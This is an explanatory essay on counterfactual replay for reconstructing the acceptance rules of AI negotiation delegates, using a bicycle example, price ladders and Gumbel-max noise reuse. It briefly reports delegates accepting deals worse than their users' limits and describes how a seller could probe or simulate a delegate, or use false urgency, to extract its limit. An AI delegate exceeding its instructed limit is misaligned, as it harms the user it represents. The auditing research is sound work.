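# Counterfactual replay of AI negotiators to reconstruct their decision rules

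## What is replayed, and what the replay is meant to find

Counterfactual replay is a way of studying an AI agent after it has negotiated on a user's behalf. An investigator uses the log to return the agent to an earlier point in the negotiation, changes one thing (an offer, a message from the other side, or the user's instructions), and runs the agent again. The investigator hopes to learn which prices the agent would have accepted and what rule it follows when making concessions, since the log alone doesn't settle either question.

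The agent is usually a large language model with written instructions and a few tools for making and answering offers. It acts as a delegate, negotiating for a person or firm (the principal or user) with a counterparty that may be human or another AI. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), delegates traded real goods for 69 of the AI company's employees. Each employee told a model in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices, and the company turned the answers into instructions. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, varying the models. In the one that counted, the delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. The same broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 in one copy and for $38 in another, where a weaker model represented the seller. A seller who got the lower price would have reason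 to ask what price the delegate had been prepared to accept.

### The bicycle negotiation

In an invented example that the argument will keep returning to, a user wants a second-hand bicycle and tells a delegate to pay at most $500. In each of six rounds, the seller names a price, and the delegate either accepts it or makes a counteroffer.

| Round | Seller asks | Delegate answers |
|---|---|---|
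| 1 | $600 | $395 |
| 2 | $540 | $425 |
| 3 | $500 | $445 |
| 4 | $480 | $455 |

The seller then sells to someone else, and the user asks whether the delegate would have accepted $470. The log doesn't show this, because the seller never asked $470. It does show that the delegate turned down $500 and then $480 with rounds left, though its instructions allowed both prices, so the $500 limit doesn't explain the refusals.

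### Limits, thresholds and concessions

A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses reservation prices to define each party's payoff. At price p, a buyer with reservation price b gains b − p, and a seller with reservation price s gains p − s. Both gain nothing if there is no deal. When b is at least s, the prices from s to b form the zone of possible agreement. If the bicycle's seller would have gone down to $450 and the buyer up to $500, the zone is $50 wide, and they are bargaining over how to split that $50.

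The instructed limit is the worst price the user told the delegate it may accept. Bergemann and colleagues write the reservation price into the delegate's instructions as a hard limit, so the two are the same. Outside an experiment they can differ. For example, a user willing to pay up to $550 may say $500 to leave some room to negotiate. The instructions may also contain more than one price. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, gives each simulated user a price at which the delegate may accept on its own and a worse one that it must never go past. The delegate has to ask the user about any price between them.

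A replay is meant to find the reservation price that the delegate's behavior implies, which may differ from both the user's true reservation price and the one in the instructions. The instructions state a limit explicitly, but the delegate may not follow it. Across the 17 models that Liu tested, between 1% and 26% of episodes ended in a deal worse than the user's limit. The bicycle delegate, if it errs at all, errs the other way, by refusing prices it could have accepted.

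A single refusal doesn't reveal that price. A language model picks its words partly at random, so from the same point in a negotiation it may accept $470 on one run and refuse it on the next. The acceptance curve gives the probability of acceptance at that point for each price, and the acceptance threshold is the price at which the probability is one half. For a buyer, this threshold can be well below the reservation price, b, because bargaining continues after a refusal. The continuation value, V, is what the delegate expects to gain by refusing now and continuing to bargain. A buyer that compares V with the gain from accepting a price p accepts when b − p ≥ V, so its threshold is b − V. With b = $500 and V = $35, the bicycle delegate would refuse both $480 and $470 in round four, but would still pay $500 in round six, when it has nothing to gain by waiting.

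Some automated negotiators have a threshold written into their code. In the freight-price tournament that de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, the simplest engine, acting as a seller, accepts an offer at turn τ out of T once the offer reaches

θ(τ) = F + (A − F)(1 − τ/T)^γ

where A is an ambitious target, F a floor, and γ a number that bends the path between them. F sits somewhat above the engine's true minimum, which comes into play only on the last turn. Even with a rule this rigid, then, someone who measured the threshold only on earlier turns would place the limit too high.

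A concession strategy is the rule by which a negotiator changes its offers over time and in response to the other side. The freight engine's offers do not depend on the other side. It opens at a fixed price and makes each concession a constant fraction of the one before. The bicycle delegate raised its offer by $30, $20 and $10. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance from first to last offer by the number of offers after the first, which gives a mean concession of $20. Bergemann and colleagues instead measure each step as a share of the remaining distance to the reservation price, which gives 29%, 27% and 18% if that price is $500. Neither measure shows which rule produced the offers. The seller came down by $60, $40 and $20, so the delegate may have raised its offer by half of the seller's latest concession each time. Or it may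 reduce its raise by $10 each round no matter what the seller does. Both rules fit the log, and only a run with different asking prices would show which one the delegate follows.

An analyst who already knows a negotiator's rule can learn a lot from its logs without re-running anything. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, trained three standard prediction models on the offers of simulated buyers. They recovered the private budget to within a twentieth of the possible range in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle. But all the buyers followed the same formula, under which offers climb to the budget by the final round. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) draws on similar knowledge. Its simulated counterparty's offers follow a known rule plus noise, cut off at the reservation price, so an offer stuck at the cut-off is a strong clue to that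 price. Nobody has such a formula for a language model that bargains in its own words, which is why replay could be useful there.

### From log to restart

Restarting a language model is simple in principle because nearly all of its situation at a given moment is text. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines the state from which an agent decides as the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation), its tool descriptions, and the full message history.

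A delegate's system prompt contains its role, the item and the instructed limit, and the history contains everything since. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, the delegate acts by calling tools. It can make a binding offer, accept or reject the current one, send a non-binding message, or look up past market prices, which then become part of the history. Before acting, the model also writes private reasoning that the counterparty never sees. Separating offers from messages lets an investigator locate the offer they want to change, whereas in free conversation it is often unclear whether "something like 470" is an offer at all. If the user stays involved, the record also needs to include their private exchanges with the delegate. Pan and colleagues let delegates consult their users privately during the negotiation, and a remark such as "don't lose this one" could plausibly change the next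 offer as much as anything from the seller.

Gaps in the record can make replay impossible. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also entered language models in their tournament and later reconstructed a few of those negotiations from saved calls. The saved calls contained the model's own moves but not the counterparty's offers, which had appeared only in the prompt. The researchers could therefore trace the model's moves (one model, acting as seller, lowered its price from $2,734.31 to $2,604.91 over five turns) but could not recreate the situation in which it made them.

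The prefix is the part of the log before the change. If the log is complete, ordinary developer tools can restart an agent from the prefix. Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, explains how to fork a saved session, which copies its history into a new session and leaves the original unchanged. LangChain's *Use time-travel* covers the same operation for its LangGraph toolkit, where the developer can also alter the saved state before resuming. Anthropic warns that a fork copies the conversation but does not copy or restore the files the agent was using. A delegate that kept its budget in a spreadsheet would therefore resume with the current version of the spreadsheet, including any edits made after the prefix ended.

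Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter procedure for multi-agent systems in *Repair or Resample?*. The system restarts from the beginning. Until the point chosen for the change, the replay software checks each model or tool request against the log and returns the recorded result, stopping if the request doesn't match. The software then applies the change, and all later calls are live. The reconstruction is sound only if the surrounding program behaves deterministically given the recorded results and any relevant outside state has been reset. On 536 failed runs, mostly of web tasks, restarting without recorded results reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, while replaying from a prefix did so 81% of the time. Roughly one in five prefix replays still came out differently, so it matters whether a replay makes new random draws (a fresh re-run) or reuses the original ones (a same-draw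 replay).

### Three kinds of edit

To change an offer, the investigator replaces the price and any wording that depends on it, such as "that's another $20 off", and leaves the rest unchanged. In the bicycle log, the investigator would replace the seller's $480 in round four with $470. Repeating this with $490, $475, $465 and other prices would trace the acceptance curve for that round. The curve may not have a threshold. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models with a fixed schedule of offers in a bargaining game, and three of them had no threshold.

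Changing a message while the price stays fixed shows whether wording alone moves the delegate. For example, the seller still asks $480 but adds that another buyer is coming at six. Liu's benchmark includes four such tactics, two of which are false urgency and an invented legal cap. In all four, the counterparty follows exactly the same concession schedule as a cooperative control, though Liu plays each episode from the start instead of from a prefix. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side's messages in finished transcripts in an assertive or an accommodating tone, used software to restore the original offers, and checked that the numbers in the messages had been preserved.

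Changing the user's instructions is more awkward, because the delegate has already acted on the old ones. If the investigator lowers the limit to $450 and restarts in round five, the history contains an offer of $455 that the delegate had no authority to make. Li and colleagues avoided a similar mismatch when they changed a negotiator's payoff table. The negotiator's earlier moves would not have fit the new table, and a model might react to the inconsistency, so they gave the table to an uninvolved reader instead. The investigator can also rerun the whole negotiation under the new limit, which gives up the prefix, or insert the change as an event, as Liu does when the simulated user tightens the limit at turn three in 30% of situations. Inserting an event shows what would have happened if the user had changed their mind, but not what would have happened with a limit of $550 from the start.

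Shah's tool allows further edits, such as forcing the agent's own action or swapping the model. It also allows a null edit, in which the investigator changes nothing and draws the decision again, and a delegate replay needs this as a baseline. If the unedited delegate accepts $480 on three replays out of ten, then a few acceptances at $470 are very weak evidence that the $10 difference affected the decision.

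### One decision, or the rest of the negotiation

A replay can stop at the delegate's next move or run to the end of the negotiation. For the question about $470, the next move may be enough, since it shows whether the delegate accepts, and replaying it doesn't require a seller. But if the delegate counters with $462, whether the user would have got the bicycle depends on the reply of a seller who is no longer available.

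One substitute for the live counterpart is the log. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies, then feeds in the original user messages that followed, word for word. In bargaining, those messages can stop making sense within a round. For example, the logged seller may lower its price to $480 after the delegate, in the edited version, has already offered $485. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) instead uses the language model GPT-4o-mini as a simulated seller and continues the conversation from a given reply many times. It scores the reply by how many of those continuations reach a deal. The paper uses this method to train the buyer, but it could also estimate how often a bicycle deal follows an offer of $462, at least with that simulated seller.

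### What has been tried, and four views of it

Replay is already used to diagnose failed agents. *ReplayRCA* (2026) counts a diagnosis as right if and only if restoring the run and correcting the suspect step makes the agent succeed. In the closest work on negotiation, Li and colleagues ran 2,880 probes on frozen transcripts, changing one thing each time, to test what a model inferred about the other side, but they did not test what it would accept. *PriceBench* (2026) recovers willingness to pay in dollars for 28 models, but from bookings. No published study appears to have recovered a delegate's reservation price by replaying logs of real negotiations, so most of the evidence has to come from bargaining experiments, re-run marketplaces and causal work on language models.

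There are four views of what a replay of the bicycle negotiation could establish. The first is that a delegate's acceptance rule can be measured like any other response, given enough runs at enough prices. The second is that whether this delegate would have taken $470 on this occasion depends on the original random draws, so an acceptance rate over fresh re-runs cannot settle it. The third, held by sceptics, is that there may be no stable rule to recover, only replies that shift with wording and context. The fourth, from the auditing of automated decisions, is that a replay need only find a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision, whether or not any rule lies behind it.

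## The case that a delegate's acceptance rule can be measured by experiment

An investigator can return a software delegate to round four a hundred times, each time with no memory of what came next, and this is the main reason to think that experiments can recover its acceptance rule. Nobody can do this with a human agent. A user who had sent one to buy the bicycle could ask afterwards whether the agent would have taken $470, but the answer would be weak evidence. By then the agent would know that the bicycle had gone and would have a motive to defend the refusals, and even an honest agent might not know what they would have done.

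*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about hiring, college admissions and other decisions that pick people from a pool. When a firm rejects a candidate, a court may need to know what rule the firm applied. Human witnesses may lie, or may not know, because people often construct their reasons after the choice. If an algorithm made the decision, an investigator with access to it can change one feature of the application, run the algorithm again and compare the results, and so "ask questions that we cannot meaningfully ask of human beings".

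Measuring the rule by experiment doesn't require anyone to understand the code. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the only way to know what an algorithm will do is to run it. Experiments suit language models because nobody can look up an acceptance price among a model's billions of parameters. But they depend on good records, and Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for experiments.

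A delegate is harder to test than a screening algorithm, which turns a file of facts about a candidate into a score. A delegate responds to a whole conversation, and its responses are partly random, so the investigator needs many runs to estimate the probability that it accepts each price.

### Asking in advance about every offer

Experimental economists have also long wanted to get a full rule from people instead of a single choice. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the usual solution to Reinhard Selten. Before him, researchers had players write down a reason for every move and then classified the reasons. In 1967 Selten proposed the strategy method, in which players learn a game by playing it and then write out a complete plan for it. In the simpler version that most experimenters now use, a player states a response to each possible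 move by the other side before learning which one it chose.

In the ultimatum game, the standard bargaining case, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Under the strategy method, the responder says yes or no to every possible offer, or names the lowest acceptable one. Under direct response, the responder sees the actual offer and answers only that one.

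The strategy method supplies data on situations that rarely arise. Brandts and Charness give the example of a game that 66 pairs played, in which only five first movers passed the decision to their partner. Direct response would have produced five observations of partners' choices, while the strategy method produced 66. The bicycle log has a similar gap at $470.

People don't always do what they said they would. Of the 29 comparisons that Brandts and Charness survey, 16 found no difference between the two methods, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. In an ultimatum game that Olivier Armantier ran, responders named a minimum and could try to revise it after seeing the offer. They tried only 5.9% of the time, most often when the offer fell just short of the minimum. So stated rules seem least reliable near the threshold, where questions like the one about $470 tend to fall.

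More recent experiments found larger gaps. In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger randomly assigned 78 online responders to answer either a single real offer or every possible offer, without telling the proposers. Those who saw a single offer accepted 92% of the time, and those who answered every possible offer accepted about 20 percentage points less often. In a later laboratory experiment, the gap was 18 points after adjusting for the size of the offer, and it grew to 27 points when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject". Brandts and Charness describe an experiment by Oxoby and McLeish in which the strategy method instead produced more acceptances. People accepted an offer of three out of ten about half the time under the strategy method, but little more than 10% of the time when they actually faced it. Because the error can go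 in either direction, a researcher can't simply correct for it.

Replay avoids this problem. Each copy of the delegate faces one price, in the middle of a negotiation, and doesn't know what prices the other copies face. The investigator gets an answer for every price, as in the strategy method, but each answer is a direct response. Asking the delegate to list the prices it would accept would take less computation, but would bring back the possible gap between what it says and what it does.

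### The price ladder

To find the acceptance curve for round four of the bicycle negotiation, the investigator chooses a series of asking prices (a ladder) and follows these steps:

1. Restore the prefix up to the end of round three, using the same version of the model and the same sampling settings.
2. Add the seller's round-four message with one price from the ladder in place of $480, and adjust any wording that depends on the price.
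3. Let the delegate make its next move. Record whether it accepts, counting a counteroffer as a refusal, and discard the copy.
4. Repeat with a new copy and new random draws until every price has enough runs.
5. Fit a curve to the acceptance rates.

The prices on the ladder must be consistent with the log. The delegate offered $445 in round three, so a seller who asked $430 in round four would be turning down a better price. The seller asked $500 in round three, so asking $520 in round four would mean raising its price. Prices from $450 to $500 fit the history. The ladder should include the original $480, which serves as the null edit described earlier.

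Suppose that the delegate has no sharp cut-off in round four, and that its chance of accepting a price x is

P(accept at x) = 1 / (1 + exp((x − 473) / 8))

The acceptance threshold is $473, where the formula gives a probability of one half. The 8 sets how gradually acceptance falls off, here from 73% at $465 to 27% at $481. The investigator has to estimate both the threshold and the 8.

| Seller asks | Chance that the delegate accepts | 95% margin from 100 replays |
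|---|---|---|
| $450 | 95% | ±4 points |
| $460 | 84% | ±7 points |
| $470 | 59% | ±10 points |
| $480 | 29% | ±9 points |
| $490 | 11% | ±6 points |
| $500 | 3% | ±4 points |

On this curve, the delegate would accept $480 in roughly three runs out of ten and $470 in about six out of ten, so the refusal of $480 in the log was more likely than not, but not certain. These rates answer the user's question if the user wants to know what the delegate tends to do.

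### How many replays it takes

If a delegate accepts a price with probability p, the 95% margin of error after n replays is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If an investigator counts 59 acceptances in 100 replays at $470, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41/100), or just under ten percentage points. The true rate probably lies between 49% and 69%, so the investigator can't be sure that $470 is below the threshold. Halving the margin takes four times as many replays.

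Two prices are easier to compare when their acceptance rates are far apart. With 100 replays at $480 and 100 at $470, the investigator would expect a difference of 30 percentage points with a margin of error of 13, which is enough to show that the $10 mattered. With ten replays at each price, the margin of error would be over 40 points.

Fitting one curve to the whole ladder makes better use of the runs, because the results at $460 and $480 also help estimate the acceptance rate at $470. With 100 replays at each of the six prices, the margin of error at $470 shrinks from about ten percentage points to under six, and the investigator can locate the threshold to within about $1.80. These gains depend on the acceptance rates roughly following the assumed curve. A delegate that accepted $480 more often than $470, perhaps because it treats a sudden price cut as a warning sign, would not fit, and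 the twelve-model experiment mentioned earlier suggests that some models may have no threshold at all. The raw acceptance rates are therefore worth checking before trusting the fit.

The investigator can also use fewer replays by choosing prices as the results come in. A replay is most informative about the threshold when its outcome is most uncertain. At $500, where this delegate nearly always refuses, a replay provides about an eighth as much information about the threshold as one at $473. The investigator can raise the price by $5 after each acceptance and lower it by $5 after each refusal, so that it drifts toward the threshold, where acceptances and refusals are equally likely. Another option is to refit the curve after every batch and run the next batch near the estimated threshold. Locating the threshold to within $4 would take about 120 replays spread evenly over the six prices, or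 about 60 close to $473 plus a few to find that range.

Repeatedly halving the price range would be faster still if the delegate always gave the same answer to the same price. But if its answers were partly random, a single unlucky reply would send the search into the wrong half.

Together, these runs produce the threshold for only one round of one negotiation. That threshold may be well below the reservation price, and each further round needs its own ladder.

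### Making replays cheaper

The best evidence on the resources replay requires comes from customer service. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, an IBM Research system that looks for conversations in which a service agent fails. Testers usually run the agent against a simulated customer many times, starting from the beginning each time. DIVERT runs a few full conversations and then branches off from the middle of them.

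Before each customer turn, DIVERT saves a snapshot of the conversation so far, the internal states of the agent and the simulated customer, the state of the agent's tools and databases, and the random seed. A language model then picks the customer turn whose replacement seems likely to change the agent's behavior most and writes three alternatives. DIVERT chooses the alternative least similar to the original, reloads the snapshot from just before that turn, inserts the new message and runs the conversation to its end. An investigator with a price ladder could use the same snapshots but would make a much smaller edit.

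On airline tasks, a branch used about 3,300 agent tokens (the word fragments that a model generates), 19.6% fewer than the 4,100 or so in a full conversation. Averaging over airline, retail and telecom tasks, Nakash and colleagues found 13.6 failures per 100,000 agent tokens with twelve full conversations per task, and 16.2 with eight full conversations and four branches. Branching alone raised the rate to 15.1. Part of the gain came from DIVERT's choice of provocative messages, which wouldn't be part of a price ladder.

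More important for replay, conversations rarely repeat when they are restarted. When Nakash and colleagues ran the same task repeatedly from the beginning, only about 0.5% of the tokens belonged to an opening that was identical across runs. With branches, the share was between 35% and 58%. An investigator who restarted the bicycle negotiation from round one would almost never have the same negotiation by round four, so the price would not be the only difference between runs.

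At 3,300 tokens per branch, the 600 replays of the bicycle ladder would produce about two million tokens. That would cost about $20 at the price Nakash and colleagues list for GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, plus a charge for reading the prefix in each replay. The cost could be lower because the ladder needs only the delegate's next move, but a model that reasons at length before each move would raise it.

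The number of replays grows quickly when the investigator doesn't know which messages mattered. Testing six prices in each of four rounds, with 100 runs each, takes 2,400 replays, and a procurement negotiation may contain hundreds of messages that could have influenced the outcome. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) present BranchPoint-Latent, a system designed to predict which events are worth replaying. It turns a log into a graph of events and computes 13 features for each event, such as how central it is in the graph and how much it differs from what came before. A small statistical model, trained on the results of earlier replays, then ranks the events by their likely effect.

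Cha and colleagues tested the rankings on 37 families of logs with 163,815 events. They measured what share of the most influential events, as determined by replay, were among the five the system recommended. For kinds of logs absent from the model's training data, the share was 93%, compared with 73% for an earlier, simpler version and 45% for random choice. A method that searched for the events by running an average of 11.8 replays per log reached 91%.

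These figures may not carry over to negotiation. Cha and colleagues got them from replays that removed an event instead of altering a price, and every replay was deterministic. Most of the logs came from adapted question-answering, summarization and coding datasets. The researchers say that other kinds of edit would require recalibration. A partly random delegate would also need enough replays per event to separate a real effect from noise. The important moments in a four-round bicycle negotiation are obvious, so such a system would be more useful to a firm with thousands of long logs and a limited budget for replays.

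### Whether the seller could use the same method

If an investigator can measure the delegate's acceptance curve, the seller might try to measure it too, then ask for the most the delegate will pay. Economists and computer scientists have studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before moving. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), the simulating player learns exactly what the other will do.

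The effects of simulation depend on the game. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the player who runs it. Haggling over the price is a game of this kind once a deal is certain. In other games, simulation can hurt both sides. In one of the paper's examples, two partners could run a profitable business together, but one could use simulation to learn the other's password and steal the money. The other partner foresees this and declines the project. Similarly, a user who expected the seller to discover the $500 limit and insist on that price would have little reason to send a delegate.

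But being simulated can sometimes be an advantage, because it makes a commitment believable. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which only the simulated player benefits. Suppose the bicycle's seller will go no lower than $450 and can verify that the delegate refuses everything above $455. The seller then has to choose between $455 and no sale, so the delegate's user would want the seller to run the ladder.

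Whether the seller can predict the delegate's random draws also matters. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) compare a simulation that reveals an agent's exact action with one that reveals only its probabilities. A player facing an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors at random can win every game by knowing its exact action, but gains no advantage from knowing only that each move has a probability of one third.

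In the bicycle example the difference is about $11. If the seller's floor is $450 and a refusal in round four ends the negotiation, a seller who knew the acceptance curve would do best by asking about $470, for a gain of $20 with probability 0.59, or nearly $12 on average. If the delegate also has a highest acceptable price on each occasion, which varies with the draws as the curve describes, a seller who could foresee the draws would ask that price whenever it was above $450 and gain about $23 on average. Unpredictable draws therefore give the user some protection even if the seller learns the curve.

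The seller needs a faithful copy of the delegate to run the ladder. Kovařík and colleagues note that the owner has to be willing to disclose the agent and might hand over a false version or change it afterwards. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from a real negotiation. The bicycle's seller has the public messages but not the delegate's instructions or its private exchanges with the user. A seller who had the instructions could read the $500 limit there and wouldn't need replay to find it.

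A seller who doesn't have the delegate's instructions could rent the same model, write instructions with different price limits, and see which limit best reproduces the offers of $395, $425 and $445. The result would depend on how closely the invented instructions resembled the real ones. A firm is more exposed if its delegate negotiates with anyone who writes to it, because a seller could open many conversations under different names and try a different price in each.

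A seller who meets the same buyer repeatedly can also build an imitation of that buyer from past negotiations. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a repeated game between a buyer with a private budget of 63 and a seller with a private cost of 43. A language model reads the earlier episodes, summarizes how the opponent behaves and then plays the opponent's part. Before each move, the negotiator drafts five moves, plays each one out against the imitation and makes the one with the best simulated result.

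The method improved on plain play for all three additional models that Liu and colleagues tested, both as buyer and as seller. On their reward scale, Qwen3 gained about 10 points as buyer and 19 as seller, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 3 in either role. As the history grew, the imitation also became better at picking the candidate that would do best against the real opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in a move's estimated value is at most the sum of the imitation's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the imitation's probabilities are off by at most 0.05 on each of three turns, the estimate is off by at most 0.15.

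This is enough to bargain better without access to the opponent's model, but it doesn't measure the opponent's limit. The imitation learns how an opponent usually behaves, and it still worked when Liu and colleagues drew new private values for every episode. The method also requires a history with the same opponent, which the seller of a single bicycle doesn't have.

The user's investigator is in a much better position to run this experiment. A price ladder requires the complete prefix, the delegate's original instructions and settings, and permission to run the same version of the model a few hundred times. It doesn't require the model's parameters or original random draws, so ordinary paid access is enough while the developer keeps that version available.

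## The case that a question about one negotiation needs the original random draws

On the price ladder, the bicycle delegate accepts $470 in about six runs out of ten. But the user asked about a single negotiation, in which the delegate refused $480. People who hold the second view treat that refusal as evidence about the random draws in that negotiation. A re-run with new draws discards this evidence.

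Suppose, for simplicity, that the delegate decides by drawing one of ten numbered tickets. It accepts $480 on tickets 1 to 3 and $470 on tickets 1 to 6, which matches the ladder's acceptance rates after rounding to 30% and 60%. Since it refused $480, it must have drawn one of the seven tickets from 4 to 10, and it would have accepted $470 on three of them (4, 5 and 6). So although the delegate accepts $470 in 60% of all draws, the chance that it would have accepted on this occasion is three in seven, or about 43%.

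### Where the draws come from

A language model does something similar for every token it writes. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent choosing its next action, which the paper treats as a single token. The model assigns a probability of 64% to looking up the order, 20% to escalating the case, 14% to asking for clarification and 2% to denying the request. The sampler, the part of the software that picks the token, can lay these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generate a random number and choose the action whose interval contains it. A draw of 0.5 looks up the order and a draw of 0.7 escalates the case. After that, the two runs receive different information and may never converge.

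The random draws come from a generator, a program whose output depends entirely on its internal state. Hydari and Iqbal explain that restoring this state reproduces the same text if the model, input, sampling settings and arithmetic are also the same. An investigator could therefore, in principle, recover the draws behind a delegate's refusal.

### Intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association is about which things occur together, intervention is about what happens when someone makes a change, and a counterfactual is about what would have happened on an occasion whose outcome is already known. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) say that research on language models often mixes up these levels. By Pearl's standard, the price ladder is an intervention, even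 though it starts from a real log.

A structural causal model makes the difference exact. It writes each variable as

X = f(causes of X, U)

where f is a fixed rule and U is background noise. In the bicycle example, X is the delegate's decision, its cause is the conversation so far, and U is the draw. To predict the effect of an intervention, the investigator changes the conversation and takes U from its usual distribution. A counterfactual takes three steps:

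1. Work out which values of U are consistent with what actually happened.
2. Change the conversation.
3. Apply the rule f to the changed conversation, using only those values of U.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) explains that the two procedures differ only in the noise they use. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes simulations that skip the first step as "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

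*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses a medical example. A trial can show how many patients survive with and without a drug, but not whether a particular patient who took it and lived would have died without it, because nobody can treat the same patient twice under the same circumstances. Someone who has a delegate's original random draws can come much closer to repeating a negotiation under the same circumstances.

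### Adding noise to the scores

To reuse a draw after changing the price, the investigator needs a rule that turns the draw and the new probabilities into a decision. Most of the work on language models uses the Gumbel-max method. For each possible token t, the sampler adds a random number g(t) to the logarithm of the token's probability, then chooses the token with the highest total:

choice = the t with the largest log p(t) + g(t)

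The numbers g(t) come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with probability exactly p(t). The method therefore leaves the model's behavior over many runs unchanged. It also separates p(t), which depends on the conversation, from g(t), which doesn't, so the investigator can change the conversation and keep the same random draws.

Suppose that in round four the delegate makes a single draw between accepting and refusing, and that the noise was 0.9 for accepting and 0.4 for refusing.

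| Option | Total at $480 | Total at $470 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | log 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.30 | log 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.39 |
| Refuse | log 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.04 | log 0.4 + 0.4 = −0.52 |

Refusing has the higher total at $480, as in the log, but accepting has the higher total at $470, so with this noise the answer to the user's question is yes. If the noise had been 0.2 for accepting and 1.1 for refusing, the delegate would have refused both prices and the answer would be no. Of all the noise values that lead to a refusal at $480, (0.6 − 0.3)/0.7, or 43%, lead to acceptance at $470, the same share as with the tickets.

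### Storing the noise or inferring it

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the random number generator's state at each position during the original run, then use it to regenerate the noise during the replay. Each state is only a few integers, while storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take a lot of memory.

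To keep every draw in its original place, the investigator needs to save the random number generator's state at each position, not only the seed, the number that starts the generator. If the investigator restarts from the middle of a text with the same seed, the generator's sequence also starts over, so the draw that originally chose the first token now chooses the first token after the edit.

If nobody stored the draws, an investigator can try to infer them. For each token in the log, the algorithm of Ravfogel and colleagues samples noise values such that the token written had the highest total. It then generates the edited text with those values, drawing new noise if the text runs longer than the original. Many sets of noise fit the same log, so repeating the procedure gives a range of outcomes. For the bicycle, inferred noise would give the 43%, while stored noise would give a yes or no.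 Inference also requires the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which the user of a commercial service usually can't get.

### What reused noise did in experiments

Neither group studied bargaining, so their results show only how reused noise affects text in general. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it followed the original closely through the voyage and the sighting of the island, but it ended with Maeve wishing for her lost love and getting him back. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, the story stayed the same until its last few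 words.

In a larger test, the researchers took answers to 2,000 questions from Llama and Ministral 8B, another small model. They replaced one randomly chosen token in each answer and regenerated the text after it, doing this twice per answer. For both models, the new text was closer to the original when they reused the original random draws than when they made new ones.

Reusing the noise can also reveal an effect that doesn't show up when comparing groups. Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama for census records of fictional people, and the men and women it invented had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the original noise. Most incomes stayed the same or moved in one direction, down for men who became women and up for women who became men. A similar comparison could show which of a delegate's logged negotiations would have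 gone differently if, for example, the counterparty had had a different name.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. They edited GPT2-XL, an old and small model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then asked how 75 sentences it had written about the Louvre in Paris would have turned out after the edit. About 55% of the new versions put the museum in Rome and 45% still put it in Paris. Other details changed too, and in one sentence the founder went from "Bernard le Gendre" to a pope. The same method could address a complaint that a newer version of the delegate would have bought the bicycle, though the Louvre results suggest that changing the model would alter more than the disputed decision.

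Reusing the original draws is harder in these experiments than with a single accept-or-refuse draw, because a delegate usually writes several hundred tokens of private reasoning before it acts. If the reasoning is three tokens shorter at $470, the draw that originally decided between accepting and refusing may instead select a word in the middle of the seller's message, and an unrelated draw will decide whether the delegate accepts. The draws then match only in position, and the more the reasoning diverges, the less the original refusal bears on the outcome and the more the chance of acceptance may return from 43% toward 60%.

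### What behavior alone allows

The 43% figure assumes monotonicity, which means that a lower price never turns an acceptance into a refusal on the same draw. Oberst and Sontag show that Gumbel-max always has this property when there are only two options. The assumption seems reasonable for a buyer, but fresh re-runs cannot test it because each run shows the decision at only one price.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what remains without the assumption. They define the probability of sufficiency as the chance that a cause would have produced an effect, given that neither occurred. Here the cause is a price of $470 and the effect is acceptance. If a is the acceptance rate at $470 and b the rate at $480, with a higher than b, then

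(a − b)/(1 − b) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ min(a, 1 − b)/(1 − b)

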